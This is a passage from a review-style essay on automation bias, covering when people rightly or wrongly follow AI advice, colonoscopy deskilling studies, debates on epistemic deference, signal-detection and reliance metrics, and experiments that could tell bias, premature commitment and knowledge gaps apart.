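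Earlier experiments suggest that neither low stakes nor lack of knowledge explains every failure to override. Skitka's students had little at stake, but they followed wrong directives even though they knew which instruments to believe. Participants in Klingbeil's experiment relied too much on AI advice even though their own payoffs were at stake. An experimenter could separate the two factors by teaching half of a group of crowd workers to do the task, then paying half of the trained workers and half of the untrained workers for accuracy.

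Researchers would also need to report what their participants knew. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish between knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. They found that most studies don't report enough about these kinds of knowledge to allow comparison. Many also rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which can be badly wrong.

### Misjudging one's own competence

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, measured both what people claimed to know and what they knew. Their 529 online participants played a game in which each player repeatedly ate with two simulated diners and split the bill with them. In each round, the player ordered either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. Lobster always gave the player a better result in a single round, but the simulated diners could respond to that choice in the next. An adviser called the Dining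 Guru recommended what to order, and players could consult or ignore it.

Before the game, participants rated their familiarity with games of this kind. After training, they took an 11-question test on the rules and strategy. Those who claimed more familiarity tended to do worse on the test (a correlation of about –0.30). They also said they trusted the adviser more, yet they followed it less. This was generally a mistake, because the players made the best choice 59% of the time, while the adviser was right 60% to 78% of the time, depending on the version.

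Schaffer and colleagues think that these players considered the adviser good but themselves better. Alternatively, some participants may have agreed with almost any statement in the questionnaire. They would say they knew the games and trusted the adviser, and if they weren't paying much attention, they would also do badly on the test and seldom consult the adviser. The researchers removed participants who gave the same answer to every question, but that would catch only the most obvious cases.

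If their interpretation is right, overconfidence makes people override too much, which protects them from wrong advice but also leads them to reject good advice. Underconfidence is more relevant to commission errors. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Chong and others, which found that people often blame themselves for mistakes and then keep relying on an AI that performs poorly. Such a person could pass a test of domain knowledge and still follow wrong advice because they misjudge their own ability.

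In the aircraft task, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Everyone had received feedback, so the low scorers may have sensibly concluded that they shouldn't rely much on their own judgment. Underconfidence would be a better explanation if people who were good at the task gave up correct answers when they had no feedback, and stopped doing so once they learned their scores.

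### When reliance creates the knowledge gap

A person may also lose knowledge by relying on a system. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

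The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when doctors work without it, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. Their caution is appropriate because nobody randomised the doctors or the patients. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways a statistical adjustment missed, or detection may have been falling for other reasons.

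A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first. So the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear sign that they had learned from it or lost skill.

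The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI helped doctors find more adenomas of this size. If the Norwegian doctors had come to rely on AI for small growths, their trial could have missed the effect. Also, three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and others, describes that study's result as a reassuring signal.

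Even if the Polish decline is real, it may not be a loss of knowledge. Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have grown used to letting the AI direct their attention, and searched less thoroughly without it. Researchers could test this by showing the doctors recorded colonoscopies and pausing at each growth. Doctors who had only become less vigilant would recognise it immediately, but those who had lost the knowledge would not. Manzey's students, who had used their aid for a much shorter time, diagnosed faults as well as before once it was gone.

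None of these colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors followed wrong advice. But a doctor who has become worse at finding growths alone is also less able to notice those that the AI misses. If an investigator tests her skills after a missed cancer, the result will point to a knowledge gap, even though the gap began when she came to rely on the AI. To discover this, the investigator would need a record of how well she found growths before she started using it.

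## How much deference is reasonable, and how can it be measured apart from ignorance?

An operator who makes more mistakes than an automated system has a good reason to follow it, even though doing so will lead to some commission errors. Before blaming bias for these errors, we need to know how many a sensible person would make.

### When following wrong advice is good policy

Suppose a system and an operator both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows an aneurysm. The system is right 90% of the time and the operator 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both will be right in 63, only the system in 27, only the operator in seven, and neither in three. They disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of those, or 79%.

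If the operator always follows the system, she is right in 90 cases. She makes ten commission errors, and in seven of them she gives up a correct judgement of her own. She would do the same with a colleague who had the same record, although someone who saw only those seven cases might conclude that she trusts machines over her own judgement. If she went with her own answer in every disagreement, she would save those seven decisions but lose 27 correct ones.

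This conclusion doesn't depend much on the errors being independent. If the system and the operator never erred on the same case, they would disagree on the ten cases that the system got wrong and the 30 that she got wrong, so the system would be right in 75% of disagreements. Any overlap in their errors would raise that figure.

An operator can reasonably override the system only when her evidence in the particular case is stronger than the system's record. Suppose her 70% average combines 40 easy cases, in which she is right 95% of the time, with 60 hard ones, in which she is right 53% of the time. The system is right 90% of the time in both, and she can tell which cases are easy. When she disagrees with the system on an easy case, she is right 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9)), so she should override it. If she does this and follows the system on hard cases, she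 will be right in 92 cases out of 100.

Even this operator, who makes the best possible use of what she knows, follows about six of the ten wrong recommendations, because those six are hard cases. On her own, she would have answered about three of the six correctly. An experimenter could easily mistake this for automation bias.

The example assumes that she knows how accurate she and the system are. If she thought the system was right 99% of the time, she would follow it on the easy cases too and lose the extra two correct decisions. That would be a mistake, but it need not come from a special regard for machines.

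### Does an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about human experts. Hardwig (1985) points out in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody could gather the evidence for everything they believe. He argues that a person can still have good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think someone else has the evidence. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number.

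Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is a good one. The layperson may have to accept that it isn't, "even though it still seems good to him."

Unlike Hardwig's layperson, operators such as pilots and radiologists have training of their own and may be better than the system at some kinds of case. The layperson's reason to defer is the belief that the expert has done the necessary research, whereas an operator often knows only that the system has usually been right.

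Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a stronger kind of deference, called pre-emption. If I judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than be added to them. Zagzebski applies this to machines, such as satellite navigation, as well as to people.

The philosopher Joseph Raz defends pre-emption with an argument about track records. Suppose the operator in the example follows the system in only half of their disagreements and cannot tell in which ones it is right. She will be right in 80 cases (63 + 13.5 + 3.5) instead of 90, because each time she contradicts the system she relies on her own weaker judgement. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to make the same point. When a green light flashes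 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right in only 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

But Raz's argument assumes that no other relevant information is available. An operator who can recognise the easy cases does better by overriding the advice in those cases than by always following it. The argument is a good one against arbitrary second-guessing, but it doesn't show that she should ignore what she knows about the particular case.

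Her own judgement is useful even if she will follow the system anyway. When the two agree, the system is right 95% of the time (63/66), compared with 79% when they disagree. If she let the advice replace her own reasons, she would be 90% confident either way and would not know which cases needed checking again. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy that an authority's belief supports a conclusion better when combined with an independent reason.

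Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people unable to reject outrageous claims. If a pastor whom I regard as a moral authority tells me that women are morally inferior to men, and his word replaces all my other reasons, I have no reasons left to disagree. Zagzebski answers that I can stop regarding him as an authority. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, supports pre-emption but thinks this answer fails. Someone who learns that a red lamp is lighting a room can no longer treat an object's red appearance as evidence that the object is red or that there is no lamp. Similarly, people cannot discredit an expert with reasons that the expert's word has cancelled.

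Grundmann's solution is to let the expert's word replace only those reasons that fall within the expert's field and that the expert has presumably already considered. A layperson who weighed those reasons again would count them twice or weigh them less skilfully. Evidence that the expert doesn't have, or that comes from outside the field, still counts in full.

This limit helps in thinking about automation. If a gauge seems to contradict a checklist that already takes it into account, the pilot may have misread the gauge. If the checklist doesn't use that gauge, the reading is new evidence. To tell these situations apart, the pilot has to know what information the system uses.

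People face the same difficulty with human authorities. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed him. This was sensible if the instructor had thought of everything Bocheński had, but Bocheński had no way of knowing whether he had.

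### Reasons to stop trusting an adviser

Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert's view because of something about the expert, such as a financial interest, dishonesty or pressure from colleagues. For a machine, the equivalent might be a broken sensor or a task it was not designed for. Grundmann also allows laypeople to reject an expert's claim if they have evidence that other experts disagree, that the claim contradicts itself, or that it conflicts with another field. If five friends share a restaurant bill of €242 and one of them calculates that each owes €450, the others can tell he is wrong without doing the division, because one share cannot be larger than the whole bill.

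Grundmann does not think people should reject a claim just because it seems absurd, since many true claims seem absurd to people without the relevant training. For example, in the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the prize, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds, but about 85% of people don't switch. Grundmann accepts the awkward consequence that if a trusted doctor in an isolated community prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, a patient with no access to other medical opinion might have no rational ground to refuse.

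This seems too strict for machines, because some faults produce absurd results. Suppose a system malfunctions once in 1,000 cases and gives absurd-looking advice in half of those, while a working system gives such advice once in 10,000 cases. Absurd-looking advice then has an 83% chance of coming from a malfunction. But if the system often detects things its users miss, and its good advice looks absurd to them once in 100 cases, the chance is only about 5%. So as a system becomes more capable than its users, their surprise becomes a weaker reason to override it.

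### The cost of checking

An operator who has doubts can check the evidence before deciding, but checking takes time. Suppose that a wrong decision is as bad as losing 100 minutes of work, and that a check catches 80% of wrong advice and never leads the operator to reject correct advice. If the system is right 90% of the time, it is worth spending up to eight minutes on a check (0.10 × 0.80 × 100). If the operator has already formed a judgement, a check is worth up to 16 minutes when she disagrees with the system, but less than four when she agrees. If the system is right 99% of the time, a check is worth less than one minute on average.

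Even a perfectly rational operator would check less as the system improved, so a failure to check is not always a sign of bias. Hardwig observes that scientists don't repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it." An operator's decision to check should likewise depend on the stakes and on how doubtful the advice seems. In Skitka's flight task, checking the gauges took only a glance, but a wrong button press probably seemed almost harmless. In a real engine fire, shutting down the healthy engine could kill everyone on board, so a few seconds of checking would be worthwhile even with an extremely reliable checklist.

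To decide how much to check, operators need to know how reliable the system is, and they may not learn this from their work. *Is your machine better than you?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, models a person supervising a machine that makes repeated recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, she tries to make the best choice for each patient instead of experimenting to learn about the machine. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, explains that this setting can itself prevent her from learning whether the machine makes better decisions than she does. Someone who keeps overriding a machine may therefore have no prejudice against algorithms.

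People who rarely override can have a similar problem, depending on which outcomes they see. A biopsy shows whether a suspicion of cancer was correct, but without one, the doctor may not find out for years. Her learning is then limited by how rarely she orders biopsies, not by how rarely she overrides the advice. But a doctor who obeys every drug alert never finds out which of the drugs would have been safe, and her experience would be the same whether 10% or 50% of the alerts were false. She could trust the alerts for years without this being a premature commitment, because she has seen nothing that should change her mind.

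### Telling wrong advice from right advice

To judge whether someone defers too much, we need to know how often they override right advice as well as wrong advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, takes account of both. Here the signal is wrong advice, so overriding wrong advice is a hit, overriding right advice is a false alarm, and a commission error is a miss.

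The theory supposes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how likely it is to be wrong, which we can represent as a number. Wrong advice tends to produce higher numbers than right advice, but the two overlap. The operator overrides whenever the number is above her threshold. If the numbers for right and wrong advice follow two bell curves of equal width, her hit rate H and false-alarm rate F give her sensitivity, d′, and her override threshold, c:

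d′ = z(H) – z(F)

c = –½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes –2.05. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is zero for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the centres, and a person with a higher threshold needs more evidence before overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes these formulas for scoring how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work.

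The table compares two operators who receive yes-or-no advice that is right 90% of the time.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden (hits) | 40% | 40% |
| Right advice overridden (false alarms) | 2% | 35% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| Override threshold (c) | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| Correct final decisions | 92.2% | 62.5% |

Both operators follow 60% of the wrong advice, so they would score the same in a study that counted only commission errors. But A can tell right advice from wrong fairly well and overrides cautiously, while B can barely tell them apart. A's overrides are right 69% of the time and B's 11%, hardly better than if he had picked recommendations to override at random.

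If following wrong advice and overriding right advice are equally bad, A is not too cautious. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so she should override only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to arise from wrong advice as from right advice. At a threshold of c, this ratio is e^(d′c), so her best threshold is ln 9 / 1.80, or 1.22. Her actual threshold of 1.15 is close to that. Moving to 1.22 would slightly raise the share of wrong advice she follows, to about 63%.

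For B, the same formula gives a threshold of about 17, so he should never override. His final decisions would then be correct 90% of the time instead of 62.5%, even though his commission errors would rise from 60% to 100% of the wrong recommendations. A campaign to reduce commission errors could do harm if it encouraged people like B to override more.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the advice is right. If following wrong advice were nine times as harmful as overriding right advice, A's best threshold would be zero, and she should override 82% of the wrong advice and 18% of the right advice. Her actual rate of 40% would then be much too low. If the two mistakes were equally harmful and the advice were right 99% of the time, someone with A's sensitivity should override only about 5% of the wrong advice. Experiments in which advice is often wrong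 may therefore lead people to override more than they reasonably would at work.

Studies apply the theory in different ways, so their numbers are not always comparable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts taking right advice as a hit, which reverses the meaning of a high threshold. Its model covers people who form a judgement before they see the advice, and it shows how hard it is for them to be right more often than a good system. If the 70%-accurate operator accepted 90% of the right advice that contradicted her and rejected half of the wrong advice that did, she would be right 90.8% of the time (63 + 24.3 + 3.5), less than one percentage point better than by always following the system.

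*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) treats the event itself, such as an engine fire, as the signal, and shows that the best policy is then to have two thresholds, one for when the system raises an alarm and another for when it doesn't. A pilot should need less evidence from the gauges to believe there is a fire after an alarm. An unsteady reading might reasonably convince the pilot after an alarm but not without one, so someone who treats the same evidence differently after seeing the advice has not necessarily committed to the answer too early.

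A system's design can also shift the threshold without changing overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, cannot reveal this shift. It reports that "hypothesis-driven" systems, which help people weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, left people's thresholds about where they were without AI.

### Why low sensitivity is not the same as ignorance

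*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the supervision of AI as a signal detection task, points out that poor attention and motivation can impair detection, just as poor training can. The warning signs may also be hidden or arrive too late. B may know as much as A but never look at the evidence, so B's low sensitivity does not prove a knowledge gap. A's high threshold does not prove trust in the system either.

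A's scores are ambiguous too. Imagine an operator who checks only 40% of recommendations and follows the rest without looking. When she checks, she catches all the wrong advice and mistakenly overrides 5% of the right advice. Overall she has 40% hits and 2% false alarms, like A, but her problem is that she checks too little, not that her threshold is cautious. If she checked everything, her final decisions would be correct 95.5% of the time. An operator who looked at everything but understood only 40% of the cases would also have A's scores.

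Many experiments also include very few wrong recommendations, which makes it hard to estimate one person's sensitivity. In Manzey's first life-support experiment, each student received 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, so a student's hit rate could only be 0% or 100%. The formula gives infinite values for both rates, and a standard correction is to add half an event to each count. For a student who had overridden none of the correct diagnoses, the estimated sensitivity would then be 1.3 if she followed the wrong one and 2.6 if she rejected it, so a single decision would double her score. Researchers can combine the results of many students, but the average may not describe any individual student.

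### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Researchers have not agreed on a single way to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, found three common ways of conceptualising it and clear gaps in what studies measure. By the conventional definition, reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Appropriateness then depends on the outcome of each decision, so even the best possible operator in the example of easy and hard cases relies inappropriately whenever the system is wrong about a hard case.

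Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead evaluate the person's policy for using advice. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer with the better expected result. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure discrimination loss as the gap between the person and an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI equally often.

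In the example with easy and hard cases, the ideal score is 92%, two percentage points better than always following the system. An operator who always follows it therefore has a reliance loss of two points and no discrimination loss. Another operator might override the system in 5.6 of every 34 disagreements, as often as is ideal, but choose which ones at random. He has no reliance loss, but his accuracy is 86.7%, a discrimination loss of 5.3 points. He therefore makes worse decisions than the first operator, even though the first looks more biased.

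Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved performance, and Bansal's team suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

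In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that always following it would have beaten every group of participants. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding the human answers to the AI's advice. In such a task, almost any independent judgement hurts performance, so reluctance to override is hardly a fault.

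The third experiment, the earlier study by Fogliato and others, is the most relevant to premature commitment. Participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and making their own prediction before seeing the computer's made no detectable difference to their performance. Guo and colleagues found that those who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. If seeing the computer's prediction early distorts how people read the evidence, we would expect judging first to help them distinguish good predictions from bad ones, and it didn't. They may have followed the computer less only because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

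The method requires the person's own answer as well as the final decision, and it assumes that they considered both their answer and the AI's. It therefore doesn't fit someone who never formed a judgement or never looked at the AI's. In the main reanalysis, the ideal decision-maker also had something close to hindsight, because the researchers worked out the best choices from the outcomes of the same cases. This can make people's discrimination look worse than it was, although Guo and colleagues say their conclusions held up under a more conservative method. They also acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or one's own.

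### Scores based on the first answer

Schemmer and others proposed a simpler pair of measures that also start from the person's own answer, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

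An operator who always follows the system scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The ideal operator in the example scores 93% and 54%, so a low self-reliance score doesn't necessarily mean the operator made a mistake. To interpret the scores, researchers also need to know how often the system is right and what the person could have known about each case.

The self-reliance score doesn't fully exclude ignorance, even though it includes only cases in which the person's first answer was right. As in the aircraft task, some of those answers will be lucky guesses, which people have no reason to stick to when a good system disagrees. The measures also assume that recording a first answer doesn't change what people do next, which is doubtful because people may become attached to that answer.

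None of these measures can identify premature commitment, because it depends on the order of events. If we shuffled all of a person's decisions, the signal detection scores, Guo's two losses and Schemmer's two ratios would stay the same. A person who decided on the first day that a system was reliable, and never reconsidered, could have the same threshold as someone who reached that view after checking hundreds of cases. A person who settles on the recommended answer before reading the evidence may have the same sensitivity as someone who can't understand the evidence.

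## Which experiments can separate the three explanations?

Reliance scores describe what people do with advice. To find out why people follow it, an experimenter has to change something and see whether they still do. The table lists six such changes and what each explanation predicts for people who have been following wrong advice, assuming that explanation is the only cause of their errors.

| Change | Automation bias | Premature commitment | Knowledge gap |
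|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the same case without advice | Errors fall | Errors fall, unless people settle early on a wrong idea of their own | Errors stay common, though guesses may vary |
| The same advice comes from a person | Errors fall if people overrate machines, but not if they are saving effort | Errors fall if the commitment is about the system, but not if it is to the answer | Little change |
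| Contrary evidence is in plain view | Errors fall if people had failed to check, but not if they discount what they see | Little change, because people read the evidence in the light of their earlier view | Little change, unless this evidence was what they lacked |
| Someone supplies the missing fact | Little change | Little change | Errors largely disappear |
| The advice comes after the evidence | Errors fall if the advice had replaced checking | Errors fall if the commitment is to the answer, but not if it is about the system | Little change |
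| People have a different early experience of the system | The difference fades once everyone has seen the same record | The difference lasts, even after everyone has seen the same record | Little change, unless the experience teaches people when the system fails |

No single change to the experiment separates all three explanations. Removing the advice distinguishes lack of knowledge from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish automation bias from premature commitment. Skitka's stories made only the third change, showing the computer and the gauges side by side. More than one explanation can also apply at once, so results will often fall between the predictions.

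### The same case without the advice

An unaided baseline shows how well people judge the same cases on their own. If they do as badly without the advice, the advice probably didn't cause their errors.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because judging a case from scratch is a different task from checking someone else's answer. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave this as a reason for comparing two sources of advice instead of advice with no advice. A doctor looking for anything wrong with a chest X-ray must search the whole image, but to check the software's report of a broken rib, she only has to look at the ribs. She might miss the fracture without the software but confirm it easily once she knows where to look. People may also try harder when they know they have no aid, in which case the baseline overstates how careful they are with one.

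A baseline for the whole group also hides individual changes. If errors rise from 16 to 22, the advice may have misled six people, or it may have misled ten and helped four. The correct-to-wrong switch avoids this problem by counting only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then adopted the wrong answer. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a review by Goddard and others that recommends this measure and reports figures of 6% to 11% for various medical specialties.

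The experimenter needs a first answer to count switches, but asking for one may change how people use the advice. The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment rarely changed it, so the measure may miss people who would have followed the same advice if they had seen it first. But an invitation to reconsider can also suggest that the first answer was wrong. Collecting the unaided answers weeks earlier can reduce both problems, but some people will then change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

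Experts may change their judgements surprisingly often even without advice. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) describes a course in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells that carried the protein PD-L1. The next day, they scored 15 of the same cases again under new labels. In 8.6% of 4,441 pairs of readings, the two estimates fell on different sides of 50%, a cutoff that matters for treatment. At the 1% cutoff, the figure was 4.1%. The trainers had chosen many cases close to the cutoffs, so ordinary cases would probably produce fewer changes. Still, if a wrong recommendation had appeared before the second reading, some of these changes would have looked like pathologists following it.

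Asking people to judge the same case twice without advice measures how often they change their answer on their own. The aircraft experiments by Kahn and colleagues didn't do this. In some trials, participants received no recommendation, but they also couldn't change their answer. We therefore don't know how often they would have switched after a second look alone.

### The same advice from a person

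People who change their answers because of advice may not trust machines more than other sources. To test this, an experimenter can keep the advice the same and change only who or what people are told it came from.

Gaube and colleagues tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half the doctors that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but their diagnoses did not differ significantly.

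However, the study did not measure how doctors performed without advice, so they could have made the errors because the cases were hard. Two of the X-rays had abnormalities in places where doctors often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

Gaube and colleagues also classified doctors as "susceptible" if they misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice. This was true of 42% of the non-radiologists, but two cases are too few to identify a susceptible person. The non-radiologists misdiagnosed about 62% of these cases. If they had all been equally skilled and the cases equally hard, about 38% of them would have got both wrong by chance (0.62²).

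A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did find an effect of the label. Doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. This time all the advice was correct, so following it more often helped them. Perhaps the wrong advice in the first experiment had made doctors more wary of the AI, but the two experiments also used different doctors.

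The aircraft experiments also compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as a human analyst's. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. For the public, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. These rates cover both good and bad advice. If the pattern is the same for wrong advice alone, most of the switches that Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias would have happened with a human adviser too.

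If people accept wrong advice equally often whether it is labelled as coming from a machine or a person, that rules out only a special regard for machines. Someone who accepts advice to save effort may accept it from anyone, and by this report's definition that is still automation bias when the adviser is a machine. A difference between the labels is also ambiguous, because people may have good reason to think one source is more accurate. The experimenter should therefore describe both sources as having the same track record.

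Experiments that compare trust in AI and human advisers also need to keep the advice the same. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with either an AI or another participant. People relied on the AI 83% of the time and on the human 65% of the time. But each adviser made its own arguments, so people may have relied on the AI more because its arguments were better. Gaube's study avoids this problem because doctors read the same advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

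### What people looked at and what they knew

Logs and eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the contrary evidence, but not whether they took it in. The life-support experiments had this limitation.

It is also unclear how people's eyes would move if they were checking the advice properly. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a pilot study of radiologists reading chest X-rays with computer-generated boxes around suspicious areas. With the boxes, they found the abnormality sooner and looked at it for longer, but took longer over the whole image. In an earlier mammography study by Gommers and others, readers with AI support also spent longer on the abnormalities and looked at less of the rest of the breast, yet their accuracy improved. Looking at less of an image therefore doesn't by itself show that someone relied too much on the advice. To show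 that, researchers would have to examine the cases with wrong advice separately and know where the contrary evidence was.

The order in which people look at the advice and the evidence could help identify premature commitment. A radiologist who reads the recommendation first, looks briefly at the evidence against it and then keeps returning to the evidence for it may have settled too early. But she would look at the image in the same way if she had correctly judged the contrary evidence to be weak.

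A knowledge test afterwards can show whether people who followed wrong advice would have recognised the error. New cases of the same kind work best, because a question about the original case hints that something was wrong with it, as the flight-planning debriefings may have done. Even then, passing a test in calm conditions doesn't show that the person could have used the knowledge during a busy flight. And someone may fail the test because they lost a skill by relying on the system.

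A more direct test is to supply the missing fact and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a doctor accepts a false mark, then learns that a harmless loop in an artery can look like an aneurysm, and rejects the mark. She may have lacked this knowledge, or the lesson may have warned her that the mark was suspect. To distinguish these, the experimenter could give another doctor an equally prominent fact about arteries that has no bearing on the case. If that doctor also rejects the mark, not knowing about the loop probably wasn't why the first doctor accepted it.

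### A worked example with 40 wrong recommendations

Suppose a group of doctors receives wrong advice on 40 yes-or-no cases. When they judge the same cases without advice, they get 16 wrong. With the advice, they follow it in 22 cases, made up of 14 of the 16 they got wrong alone and eight of the 24 they got right.

A study that counted only commission errors would report a rate of 55% (22/40). Two further comparisons help explain this rate. The doctors get two of the 24 cases wrong when they judge them again without advice, and five wrong when a colleague gives them the same wrong advice.

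| Part of the 22 errors | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible knowledge gaps | Wrong both alone and with the advice | 14 |
| Unstable answers | Right at first, wrong on a repeat without advice | 2 |
| Effects of any advice | Five with the colleague, minus two unstable answers | 3 |
| Effects of automation | Eight with the system, minus five with the colleague | 3 |

So although the doctors followed 22 wrong recommendations, only three of these errors are evidence of an effect specific to automation. The subtraction uses totals, so it can't show which three cases these were. It also assumes that the effects add up and that the doctors don't remember their earlier answers. To avoid the memory problem, the experimenter would leave weeks between judgements or give each version to a different group of similar doctors.

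The 14 cases are only *possible* knowledge gaps. A doctor might know enough to judge a case correctly but be careless both times, or she might have corrected her first mistake if the advice hadn't confirmed it. The experimenter could test for a knowledge gap by supplying the relevant fact while the wrong advice is still on the screen. If the doctors then got ten of the 14 right, and an irrelevant fact made no difference, a knowledge gap would be a good explanation for those ten.

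The difference between eight and five out of 24 is also weak evidence. If the source of the advice made no difference and the judgements were independent, a gap at least this large would arise about half of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the experimenter would need about 195 initially correct judgements for each source. The doctors are right on only 60% of the cases when working alone, so the experimenter would have to give wrong advice about 325 times from each source.

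The simple comparison with the baseline works well here. Errors rise from 16 to 22, and this increase of six equals the three errors caused by any advice plus the three caused by automation. If the two cases that the doctors got right only with the wrong advice were also unstable answers, they cancel out the two unstable answers that became wrong. Counting correct-to-wrong switches gives eight, because it includes the unstable answers that became wrong but not those that became right.

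Nor are all six of the errors caused by advice necessarily unreasonable, since the doctors may have had good reason to defer.

### Adding timing and first exposure

None of the four numbers measures premature commitment. A doctor who accepts the recommended answer and then lets it influence how she reads the X-ray might do the same with a colleague's advice, so her error would count as an effect of advice in general. If she accepted a salesman's praise of the system years ago and never reconsidered it, her error would count as an effect of automation. If she settled too early on a wrong idea of her own, her error would count among the 14 possible knowledge gaps.

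To identify commitment to the answer, an experiment has to give people the same advice at different times. One group could see the recommendation with the X-ray, while another studies the X-ray first, without recording an answer, and then sees the recommendation. Both groups should have the same total time, or the second might do better only because it looked for longer. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites work by Kunar, Drew and others suggesting that people rely too much on computer marks, especially when the marks appear with the image, and less when they appear after an initial decision. That result fits commitment to the answer, but it also fits a failure to check, because people who have already searched an image can't use the marks as a substitute for searching it.

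To test whether people commit too early to a view of the system, an experiment has to vary their first experience of it. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, every radiologist saw the AI's run of successes first, so the experiment can't show whether those successes made them follow its later mistakes. Testing that would have required a second group whose first suggestions included some wrong ones.

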